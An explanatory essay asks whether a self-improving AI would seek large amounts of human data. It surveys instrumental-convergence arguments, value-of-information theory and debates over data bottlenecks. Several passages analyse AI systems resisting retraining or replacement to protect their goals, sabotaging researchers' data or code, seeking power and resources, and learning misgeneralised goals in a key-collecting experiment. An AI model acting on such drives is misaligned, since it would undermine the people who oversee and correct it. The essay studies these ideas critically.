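# Self-improving AI and the demand for human data

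## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a more capable successor, which is then better at producing the next one. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least the early 1960s, and some companies now work towards it openly. Today's AI systems get most of their abilities from data, and much of that data comes from people, who wrote the text, recorded the speech, demonstrated the tasks and marked the answers. These facts suggest that a self-improving AI system would seek vast amounts of human data if more data made it more capable.

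The prediction rests on four claims.

1. AI systems will become able to improve how they learn.
2. More data makes a learner more capable.
3. A system that gains from being more capable will therefore want more data.
4. People hold the data that such a system most lacks, so it will seek human data at scale.

This chain combines claims that different people made separately, mostly for other purposes, and none of them made the whole argument. Each claim can fail while the others hold. A system might get better at learning and therefore need less data. It might benefit from more data but have no goal that greater capability would serve. Or it might seek data but generate its own because that is cheaper than getting it from people.

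Here, a system "wants" data if it reliably picks actions that bring data in, whether or not it has feelings. Similarly, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) answered the complaint that machines cannot have motives by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they had them.

### The basic terms

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained model. The two differ as a student's study habits differ from what the student knows on exam day. Good study habits learned in French also help with chemistry, where French vocabulary is mostly useless. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether a shortage of data could hold back AI progress, illustrates the difference with board games. A neural network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but the learning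 algorithm behind AlphaZero can master both.

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means improving the procedure by which a system learns, rather than teaching it another skill. Claim 1 is about this kind of improvement. For example, someone who has learned three foreign languages often learns a fourth more quickly, partly because they have found out how to practise. By contrast, a model that reads a chemistry textbook and then answers chemistry questions has learned some chemistry, but its learning algorithm hasn't changed.

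Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one cook can make a decent omelette after five attempts and another needs fifty, the first is ten times as sample-efficient. According to Forethought, current AI systems need much more data than a person does to learn something new. Claims 1 and 4 are in tension, because a system that improves how it learns may need less data from people.

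Human data is the text, recordings, demonstrations, judgements and behavioural traces that people produce. Machine-made data is training data that an AI system writes itself or gains by acting in an environment. For example, an archive of tournament chess games is human data, while the games a chess program plays against itself are machine-made. Some training data draws on both. Some companies build exercises in which a model must recreate software that programmers wrote, so the model produces the attempts but people produced the original software.

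An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with whatever else the agent wants. Most people want a driving licence, for example, because it helps them do other things, such as get to work or visit relatives. Claim 3 treats data as a similar kind of goal for AI systems.

### Three activities that share one name

"Self-improvement" can refer to very different activities. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" obscure how much projects differ in ambition. To assess the demand for human data, it helps to distinguish between an AI system revising an answer, training on its own output, and producing a better successor.

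When a system revises an answer, it writes a draft, criticises it and writes another. This requires no new training data. The underlying model stays the same, and the benefit ends with the task. The survey also reports an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

Training a model on its own output has a lasting effect on it. The model generates solutions, a test or judge scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues find that this works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where one can't. Where it works, developers can use it in place of some human data.

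Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, means that an AI system does the research needed to produce a better successor. It proposes a design, runs the experiments and trains the next model. The successor may need new data, but it may also be better because an improved algorithm learns more from the same data.

Most of the research is more modest than the name suggests. Nearly all of the surveyed papers study improvement against a fixed outside standard, and only 139 fall under automated research. These counts are rough because the papers were sorted by keyword rules and a single annotator. News coverage uses the name even more loosely. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* used "recursive self-improvement" for models that keep learning after their initial training, which need not involve a successor.

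In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) set a stricter test, which requires the system to get "better at getting better". He gave the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed. Applied to its own source code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Yampolskiy also ruled out improvements that come from buying more memory or a faster connection to information, because they don't make the system better at improving itself. By this test, collecting more data is not recursive self-improvement, however much it helps. An AI system that gets better results by gathering data is evidence for claim 2, but not for or against claim 1.

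### Early history

Good's 1962 essay already describes the main loop. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further cost, that of "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow. His guess for the date was 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

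*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its best-known form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and all later machines to be designed by ultraintelligent machines.

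In these early accounts, people supply data only at the start. Good compared training his machine to training a baby, first by demonstration and reinforcement and later by conversation. Alan Turing had made a similar proposal in 1950, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He assumed, as a first approximation, that a child-like machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. Neither expected the machine to need a civilisation's worth of text. In Good's account, the machine's growth after this training comes from better design.

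An early account of learning to learn appears in the diploma thesis of the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). It proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. The same should apply to the strategies for improving strategies, and so on. Schmidhuber's method was to apply some initial strategies to themselves, under a kind of evolutionary pressure, so that better ones could develop. All these strategies were meant to acquire new information by using information the system already had, which is closer to using data sparingly than to seeking more of it.

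In slides from a later talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI and described Good's remarks as informal. The thesis abstract is more modest. It acknowledges that the experiments showed no concrete cases of self-reference, that the computers of the time were too weak, and that the work was meant more as inspiration than as practical guidance.

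The term "seed AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list post that probably dates from late 1999, he claimed to have invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The definition does not mention data.

Alexey Turchin's draft *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) lists around 30 ways an AI might improve itself, grouped by what changes: hardware, learning, code, goals, outside resources or the number of AIs. "Data acquisition" is the first entry under learning, and learning to learn is on the same list. Turchin writes that an AI that understands human text could quickly read millions of books and find information that helps it reach its goals or continue improving itself.

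Here Turchin comes closer to the full argument than any of the other writers, but does not complete it. In the draft's entry on hardware, Turchin predicts that an AI would therefore try to build chip factories, or to take over the internet to get more computers. The entry on data acquisition has no such prediction. Turchin also thought that low-level learning supplies the most data but affects capabilities the least, while a small amount of the right information, such as the password to the AI's own computer, can matter enormously. An AI that took this view would be selective about which data it acquired.

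### Who holds each claim

Claim 1 has confident supporters. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Schmidhuber said that the only limits on self-improving AI are the speed of light and the available computing power. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, put the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a stake in the answer because his startup, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to build one. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on the subject, was more doubtful in the same article. He said that humans still choose what the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

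Support for claim 2 comes mainly from researchers who fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Forethought divides "more data" into quantity (more of what the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia pages), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills missing from the data, such as how to run factory machines). Claim 2 could be true of coverage even in a field where extra quantity adds little.

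The best-known source for claim 3 is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that any system with goals will tend to model how it works and improve itself. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a later version of the paper, Omohundro (2008) imagined a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own machine code. He thought it would look for ways around the revulsion, such as building improved versions of itself or hiring outsiders to do the work. These arguments concern improvement in general. Claim 3 also requires that data be a good way to improve compared with better code or more computers, which depends on what the system is short of.

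Even the general drive is open to dispute. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, revives the worry behind Good's selfish machine. An improved AI might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of the system that made it, and this would give the older system a reason not to improve itself. Salib argues that whether an AI does so depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning the improved version. An AI might go ahead if it could improve itself before it recognised the risk, or if it could already align the improved version. Salib considers the safer orderings, in which the AI would hold back, much more likely. If he is right, a system could fully satisfy claims 1 and 2 but not claim 3.

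Forethought again makes the strongest statement in support of claim 4, which is that efforts to improve data quality today often extract skills and knowledge that already exist in human minds or in things humans have built. In the same essay, Forethought expects this source to run out once AI systems surpass the best human experts, so the statement supports claim 4 only until then. It also describes what AI companies do, while claim 4 is about what an AI system would do.

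### The system's incentive and the developer's

Showing that a company wants data for its AI system takes different evidence from showing that the system itself wants data. The company's motive is easy to observe. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on external data has risen sharply over two years to billions a year, although they spend tens of billions on computing power. Companies buy data because better models bring in customers and keep them level with competitors, and they would do so even if their models had no goals. The spending therefore shows that developers believe claim 2 and think people hold some of the data they need, but it is not evidence for claim 3.

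Evidence that the system has its own incentive has to come from its behaviour, especially when its developer has not asked for data or has refused it. Suppose a company decides against collecting a certain set of medical records. If the company alone had wanted them, efforts to get them would stop. A system that wanted them in the thin sense above would keep trying, perhaps by looking for another source or by persuading someone that the task requires them. The remedies also differ, because laws, contracts and prices act on companies, while an AI system's behaviour depends on its training and on what its developer lets it access.

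Automated research will produce cases in between. A company might tell an AI system to make the next model better at accounting and let it choose the method. If the system then requests screen recordings of accountants at work, it has chosen the data to serve the company's aim. The more of these choices a company delegates, the more its demand for data will depend on the judgement of its AI systems, even if they never act against instructions.

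## The case that a self-improving AI would seek human data, and the case against

The case for claims 3 and 4 starts from the usefulness of information. To achieve almost anything, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and information improves those predictions. A system can use information whether its goal is to cure a disease or to sell insurance. This makes getting information a candidate for what philosophers call a convergent instrumental goal, one that agents would share even if their final goals (the things they want for their own sake) were very different.

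### Why different goals would lead to data

Omohundro argued that an AI system would be driven to improve itself because the benefits last. Many changes to its software or hardware would harm it, but a good one helps with everything it does afterwards. To find the good changes, the system first needs data about itself rather than data about people.

Omohundro also expected systems to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Data is a resource if it helps a system achieve its goals. But efficiency limits how much data the system would keep, because storing and processing useless data wastes computing power.

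The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many kinds of agent would want cognitive enhancement because better reasoning improves their decisions, and that they would value many kinds of information for similar reasons. The incentive is strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain lasting control over the future, so it would value becoming more capable very highly.

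Bostrom's discussion of resources also includes an example of how a modest goal could lead an agent to seek many resources. An agent has the goal of making 32 paperclips, and it makes them. It can't be completely certain that there are 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it tests them. Each further test would make it slightly more certain. If testing uses up nothing that the agent cares about, and it has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and keep acquiring resources for more tests. Each test collects a little data. If the goal were to make sure that a customer is satisfied, the agent would test this by questioning the customer and searching the customer's records.

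However, Bostrom did not think agents would want all information. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent might prefer to have less of it. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

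Neither writer singled out human data, so claim 4 needs a further step. Most large goals involve people, as customers, patients, voters or rivals, and an agent can predict people better if it knows how they have behaved before. Human writing also records most of what people know about other subjects. A system with almost any ambitious goal could therefore use human data, and a self-improving system could also use it to train its successor. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it does not require the AI to be hostile to people or interested in them.

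### What free evidence is worth

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, also proved the main theorem behind this argument in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). The theorem is about expected-utility maximisers, which are agents that score every possible outcome, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and pick the action with the highest total. Good proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers such an agent's expected utility.

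The proof is short. Suppose the agent would pick action A without looking. If it looks, it can still pick A whatever it sees, and it would then do exactly as well on average as before. It will switch to another action only when the evidence makes that action look better. So looking first is at least as good as not looking. In symbols, where *a* is an action, *e* is something the agent might see, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected payoff of *a* after seeing *e*:

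Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*)

The left side is the expected payoff of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing without looking. Their difference is the value of information, which is positive only if the agent might see something that would change its choice. For example, a weather forecast has no value to someone who will carry an umbrella regardless.

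The theorem depends on several conditions. Getting the evidence must use no resources, including time. The agent must expect to draw the right conclusions from it. Looking at the evidence must not change the situation, as it would if the other side in a negotiation found out that its letters had been read. The agent must also not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and its goals must stay the same.

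The condition about goals matters for self-improvement because an AI system can use data in two ways. It can read a medical file as evidence before giving advice, which leaves its goals unchanged, and Good's theorem covers this case. It can also train on a million medical files, which changes its weights and may change its goals, so the theorem doesn't cover training.

### How much data an agent would buy

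A small example shows how the value of information depends on what an agent gives up to get it. The agent has to recommend one of two films, A or B, to a stranger. It knows that 60% of people prefer A. Its payoff is 1 if it picks the film the stranger prefers and 0 otherwise. With no other information, it picks A, and its expected payoff is 0.60.

Now suppose the agent can buy a signal about the stranger, such as a record of an earlier choice, that points to the right film 80% of the time. If the agent follows the signal, its expected payoff rises to 0.80. The signal wrongly leads the agent away from A in 12% of cases but correctly leads it to B in 32%, for a net gain of 0.20.

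A second signal, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first, raises the payoff only to 0.832. If the first signal points to A, the agent will pick A whatever the second one shows, so the second is worthless. The second signal can change the choice only when the first points to B, which happens 44% of the time, and even then it raises the chance of being right only from about 73% to 80%.

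If each signal costs 0.10 and the agent must order in advance, it buys only one, because a second would raise its payoff by only 0.032. The table gives the payoff for larger orders and the net payoff at three prices.

| Signals ordered | Expected payoff | After paying 0.10 each | After paying 0.01 each | After paying 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | **0.600** | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.800 | **0.700** | 0.790 | 0.799 |
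| 2 | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.812 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.596 | 0.866 | 0.893 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.267 | **0.897** | 0.960 |
| 15 | 0.996 | −0.504 | 0.846 | **0.981** |

The agent does best to buy one signal at a price of 0.10, seven at 0.01 and fifteen at 0.001. So when the price falls by a factor of 100, the agent buys fifteen times as many signals. The gain per signal doesn't fall steadily, because a third signal can break a tie and so adds more than the second. But the payoff can never exceed 1, so the total gain from further signals keeps getting smaller.

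An agent making a single decision can therefore want some data without wanting vast amounts. It will want vast amounts if data is nearly free and it has enough to gain from its decisions, or if it has many decisions to make. If it recommends films to a million strangers with different tastes, at 0.10 per signal it will buy one signal for each stranger, a million in all, but not a second million. If it instead makes twenty recommendations to the same person, all settled by the same preference and with no feedback along the way, each signal informs all twenty, and the best number to buy rises from one to nine.

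A system's demand for human data therefore depends heavily on how broad its task is. A system that runs a building's heating needs data on when a few people are at home. A system that designs products for everyone, or trains a successor to do any job, makes far more decisions that information about people could improve. Trained models show diminishing returns to data too, although the curve is different.

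### Which data could help at all

Some observations can't help an agent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) shows how to identify them from an influence diagram, which has nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its payoff. An arrow from one node to another means that a change in the first can directly change the second.

In the film example, the stranger's taste has arrows to their viewing history and to their enjoyment of the recommended film. The agent's recommendation also has an arrow to enjoyment, which is the agent's payoff. The agent can see the viewing history but not the taste. Viewing history has no arrow to enjoyment, but it carries information about taste, which does have an arrow to enjoyment.

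The criterion applies to an agent with a single decision and to variables that the decision doesn't affect. The agent can gain from observing a variable only if it adds information about a payoff that the decision can influence, beyond what the agent's existing observations and its choice already provide. The stranger's viewing history meets this criterion, but their shoe size doesn't, assuming it is unrelated to their taste in films.

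The answer can change once the agent knows more. If the stranger honestly says which film they would prefer, their viewing history adds nothing, because it was useful only as evidence of their taste. Since one good question can remove the reason to collect a whole archive, an agent that is better at finding the most useful facts might want less data about each person.

If a variable meets the criterion, observing it would help under at least one set of probabilities and payoffs consistent with the arrows. The criterion doesn't measure how much it would help. The second signal about the stranger meets the criterion but is worth less than 0.10.

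Everitt and co-authors also asked when an agent gains by influencing a variable instead of observing it. If an agent's recommendations can change people's later tastes, and those tastes affect its payoff, the agent may gain by making people easier to please rather than by collecting more data about them.

### What the formal work on power and resources establishes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the informal arguments about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, in each of which some of the agent's actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. They then ask whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care what happens there.

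Their answer depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns any resources it uses and yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan includes taking it. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan involves taking resources from the region. This remains true even if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

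Copying someone's records could be a cheap lunch in this sense, if it used few resources and helped the agent elsewhere. But the model is a poor guide to the demand for data because its agent always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge more or less assumes omniscience. An omniscient agent can use more energy or matter, but it has nothing to learn. They suggest that agents with limited knowledge might have further convergent goals, such as gaining computing power, and leave these for future research. They also write that their model can represent intelligence enhancement only crudely. Their theorems support a drive for physical resources but don't establish one for data.

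*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Information increases power in this sense, as the film example shows. Without a signal, the agent can pick A, pick B or toss a coin between them, so its chance of being right can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With one signal, the range widens to between 20% and 80%, because the agent can follow the signal or do the opposite. The signal is just as useful to an agent that wants to annoy the stranger as to one that wants to please them.

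Tarsney's argument about free information is similar to Good's. Free information never takes away an option, because an agent can always ignore it. He then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would give something up or take some risk to get it.

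Tarsney's results also have limits. In practice, getting information almost always means giving up something else, and then comparing the options by power may not settle which is better. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict what an agent with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and gives the other three equal chances. A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to one half and gives the others one sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the veto, which rules that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third.

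An AI system deciding between an archive of medical records and a bigger computer could face the same kind of choice. The general theory doesn't settle which it would buy unless we know more about its goals. Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. He thinks it may predict relatively little if AI systems have many rivals. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, and training could make a system averse to seeking power.

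Tarsney's work therefore supports a modest version of claim 3, that agents with a wide range of goals would seek useful information if it were free. It remains unclear how much they would give up to get it, and whether they would choose human data over other ways to improve.

### Data collection without curiosity

Even if machines lack curiosity, a capable system could still look for information beyond its immediate task. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-author of the resource model, explain why in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to the more hopeful view that a superintelligence would share human emotions such as delight in discovery and would therefore treat people well. They separate the feeling of curiosity from its function. A person investigates a strange noise because they feel curious,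 while a machine could estimate how useful the answer might be and investigate when that was worth the effort.

The difficult cases are discoveries that nobody could have expected to be valuable, such as treasure found by digging up an odd patch of soil for no good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about what to investigate also come from experience, because evolution favoured the ones that proved useful. A machine could study past discoveries and learn a similar policy, such as always checking strange squawks in the bathroom but checking patches of soil only when that takes little effort. It might choose better than people do, since students are often bored by the physics of lightning even though it has more practical value than stories about Thor.

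This reply defends claim 3, but it also gives a reason to expect the search for data to end. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes an AI that wants to eat as many tasty cheesecakes as possible and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one of those galaxies trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further experiments, it would make the best cheesecake over and over. An AI that sought human data for purely instrumental reasons would likewise stop when it expected the next batch to be worth less than the resources needed to get it.

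A self-improving AI might not stop seeking human data if it had come to want data for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models could acquire such wants, much as humans did. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. If a developer trained an AI where more data always improved its results, it might learn to collect data in the same way. Its demand would then be much harder to predict, because the price and usefulness of the data would no longer limit it. The experiment shows that this kind of mistake is possible, although keys in a simple game are very different from human data.

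### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to protect their goals and improve themselves. These aims conflict if, as Salib worries, self-improvement could produce misaligned successors.

He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. Giving both systems the same goal may not solve the problem. If the goal is to maximise the number of paperclips the system itself makes, the two compete for steel.

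The two systems could still learn different goals if they instead shared a single score that counted paperclips from either of them. An AI can learn a different goal from the one its developers reward, as the AI with the keys did. The original might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while its successor, trained on the same score, finds that casting them is faster and learns to value casting. The original would regard this as a failure, even if the number of paperclips went up. It also couldn't easily copy its goals into the successor, because goals in today's neural networks are spread over billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret.

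This argument applies directly to training on human data. Salib mentions retraining on new data as one way an AI could turn itself into a different system. An AI that cared about its current goals would have a reason to avoid such retraining unless it could be confident that those goals would survive.

Whether the AI would act on that reason depends on when it gains the three abilities Salib describes (improving AI, recognising the risk and aligning AI). It could gain them in six orders.

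| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improve itself until it recognises the risk, then pause until it solves alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improve itself without pausing |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Hold back until it solves alignment |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Hold back until it can do both |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improve itself as soon as it can |
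| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improve itself as soon as it can |

Salib expects an AI to gain easier abilities first. To recognise the risk, it has to understand that it has goals and that a more powerful system might have different ones. Most people can follow this argument, and he reports that the language model GPT-4 could explain it. To improve itself, the AI also has to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. While looking for a safe design, the AI would probably find several that were capable but unsafe.

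Salib therefore thinks the most likely order is risk, improvement, alignment, so he predicts that AI progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems had any say. If alignment came before self-improvement, AI systems would have no reason to wait. But that would mean alignment was easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so Salib thinks people would probably solve alignment soon too.

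### Where that argument is weakest

The table leaves out the possibility that the AI has only partly solved alignment. An expected-utility maximiser would then create a successor, even without being certain it would be aligned, if it expected to achieve more that way than by staying as it is. Suppose an aligned successor would achieve 50% of what the AI wants and a misaligned one would achieve nothing. An AI that could achieve 10% by itself should create the successor if the chance of successful alignment is above 20%. An AI that could already achieve 45% should do so only if the chance is above 90%.

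Much therefore depends on what an AI expects to happen if it holds back. Salib points out that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, which he sees as another reason for AI systems to obstruct human progress. It could just as well make them more willing to take risks, because a system that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to lose.

An AI can also become more effective without training a successor. Salib regards faster hardware as a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks even this might change a system's goals. Looking things up seems safer still. An AI that refused to retrain itself on human data could still search human records for evidence to use in its next decision. Salib's argument gives it no reason to avoid such searches, and it might even rely on them more because it had ruled out retraining.

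An AI that would prefer to hold back might still improve itself if it expected a rival to do so first. Salib accepts that this competitive pressure drives AI companies and governments, but he thinks AI systems might cooperate more easily. There might be only a few of them at first, they might be able to predict how exact copies of themselves would act, and they might show each other their code to prove what they intend to do.

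The last suggestion is in tension with the rest of his argument. He notes that showing code would work only if the other AI could understand the relevant parts, which may be very hard. One of his main reasons for thinking that an AI couldn't align its successor is also that a system's goals are hard to read. If AI systems could read each other well enough to trust one another, they might also be able to check a successor's goals, and would then have less reason to hold back. The other two suggestions avoid this problem, but they depend on rivals being few or identical.

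Finally, developers may improve AI themselves. Salib limits his argument to systems that understand their own goals and decide whether to pursue improvement, which excludes narrower tools that people could use to build better AI. He accepts that people might push AI beyond human ability without help from self-improving systems. He speculates that AI systems might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Unless they succeeded, their reluctance to self-improve would make little difference to the demand for human data, because a company could collect the data and train the successor itself.

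## How much human data a better learner would need

If a company trains the successor itself, how much human data it should collect depends on how well the successor learns. A better learner needs fewer examples of each skill, but it might also make many more skills worth teaching, including skills that nobody has recorded.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, thinks better learners will need little human data until companies put them to work across the economy. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that progress will keep depending on real-world data that is slow and expensive to gather. Both think AI could eventually far surpass people. According to Transformer, the dispute is mostly about timing. One side thinks AI could start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other expects this to take perhaps five years,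 twenty years or longer.

### Why better software could mean less data

Davidson divides future progress into three phases and asks where a shortage of data could cause delays.

| Phase | What happens | Davidson's view of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies keep enlarging models and training until AI systems match people at AI research | Shortages might cause significant delays |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI systems speed up AI progress through better software alone | Shortages slow progress but don't stop it from accelerating |
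| Broad deployment | AI systems learn thousands of different jobs | Companies need real-world data but can gather it quickly in competitive industries |

In his account, the second phase begins when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during a software intelligence explosion. Computing power stays roughly constant in this phase, and training a model on ten times as much data takes about ten times as much computing power. A company therefore couldn't keep multiplying its training data even if it had an endless supply. Progress would have to come from getting the same ability out of less computing power and less data, which Davidson calls software progress. Running more experiments wouldn't require more data either, because researchers can test many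 training methods on the same text.

The argument assumes that software has been improving in this way, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Davidson himself finds it quite plausible that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from better data, and Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the same view. If they are right, some apparent software progress came from people writing or selecting better examples, and AI systems couldn't count on the same gains without that work.

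To match people, models would also have to learn from far less data. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), about 50,000 to a million times as much.

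Some people think this comparison is unfair because humans inherit the results of billions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a large model's weights. He thinks evolution more likely gave humans a good way of learning than the knowledge itself. People also take in far more information through their senses than through words, but those born blind or deaf miss much of it and are just as intelligent.

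Davidson takes human learning as proof that an algorithm can be this efficient. He names four ways that automated research might find one:

- better algorithms for training a model from scratch
- better learning from information that a model receives during a task, without any change to its weights
- training data that a system writes from a small amount of real data
- new approaches that many AI researchers search for in parallel

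He is unsure about training from scratch because it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. He thinks some combination of the four will probably work.

### Whether a learning algorithm transfers

Davidson expects a learning algorithm that AI systems developed inside a data centre to work on much more than computer code, because learning algorithms transfer between fields far better than trained models do. Besides AlphaZero, he gives the example of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning also transfers widely, since people can use abilities that evolved for hunting on the savannah to study string theory.

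Evolution did not select humans for their ability to do string theory, but a company could directly test learning algorithms for transfer to new tasks. It could develop an algorithm on mathematics and code, then measure how quickly the algorithm learns the video game World of Warcraft or a government's convoluted computer system. The company would keep the versions that did well and try them on a few real-world tasks.

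These examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but most don't show that it will need little data in each. A transformer has to be trained on a great many images before it can recognise what they contain. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly. Human learning is the only one of Davidson's examples that can handle a messy new field with little data, and nobody knows how to reproduce it.

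### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) also expect human data to lose its central place. They predict that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience, the data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They expect this data to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

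David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an agent needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas an archive of human games doesn't get harder as the program improves. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* also quotes their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing".

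Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake". But Davidson includes synthetic data among his four routes to better learning. He and Sutton both expect AI to rely less on human data, but they disagree about what will replace it.

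Learning from experience can still involve a lot of human data. When an AI tutor teaches a child, the child is a large part of the tutor's environment, and each wrong answer or puzzled question is human data. Such a tutor might need fewer textbooks than today's language models but record far more about its students.

### What Davidson concedes

Davidson thinks data shortages could significantly delay the first phase. AI companies have plenty of code, but few examples of what researchers call taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. If models continue to generalise poorly from one exercise to another, companies might have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of the researchers' work.

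He expects AI systems to reach what he calls the human-quality ceiling during the software intelligence explosion. The ceiling is roughly the quality of the best data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A company whose data is still below the ceiling can improve it by replacing students with leading experts. Once the ceiling is reached, there are no better human examples, so an AI system has to produce better ones itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training on its solution.

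He expects this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, someone who can't factor a huge number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. But making examples better than any that exist is harder than collecting existing ones, so each improvement would take longer.

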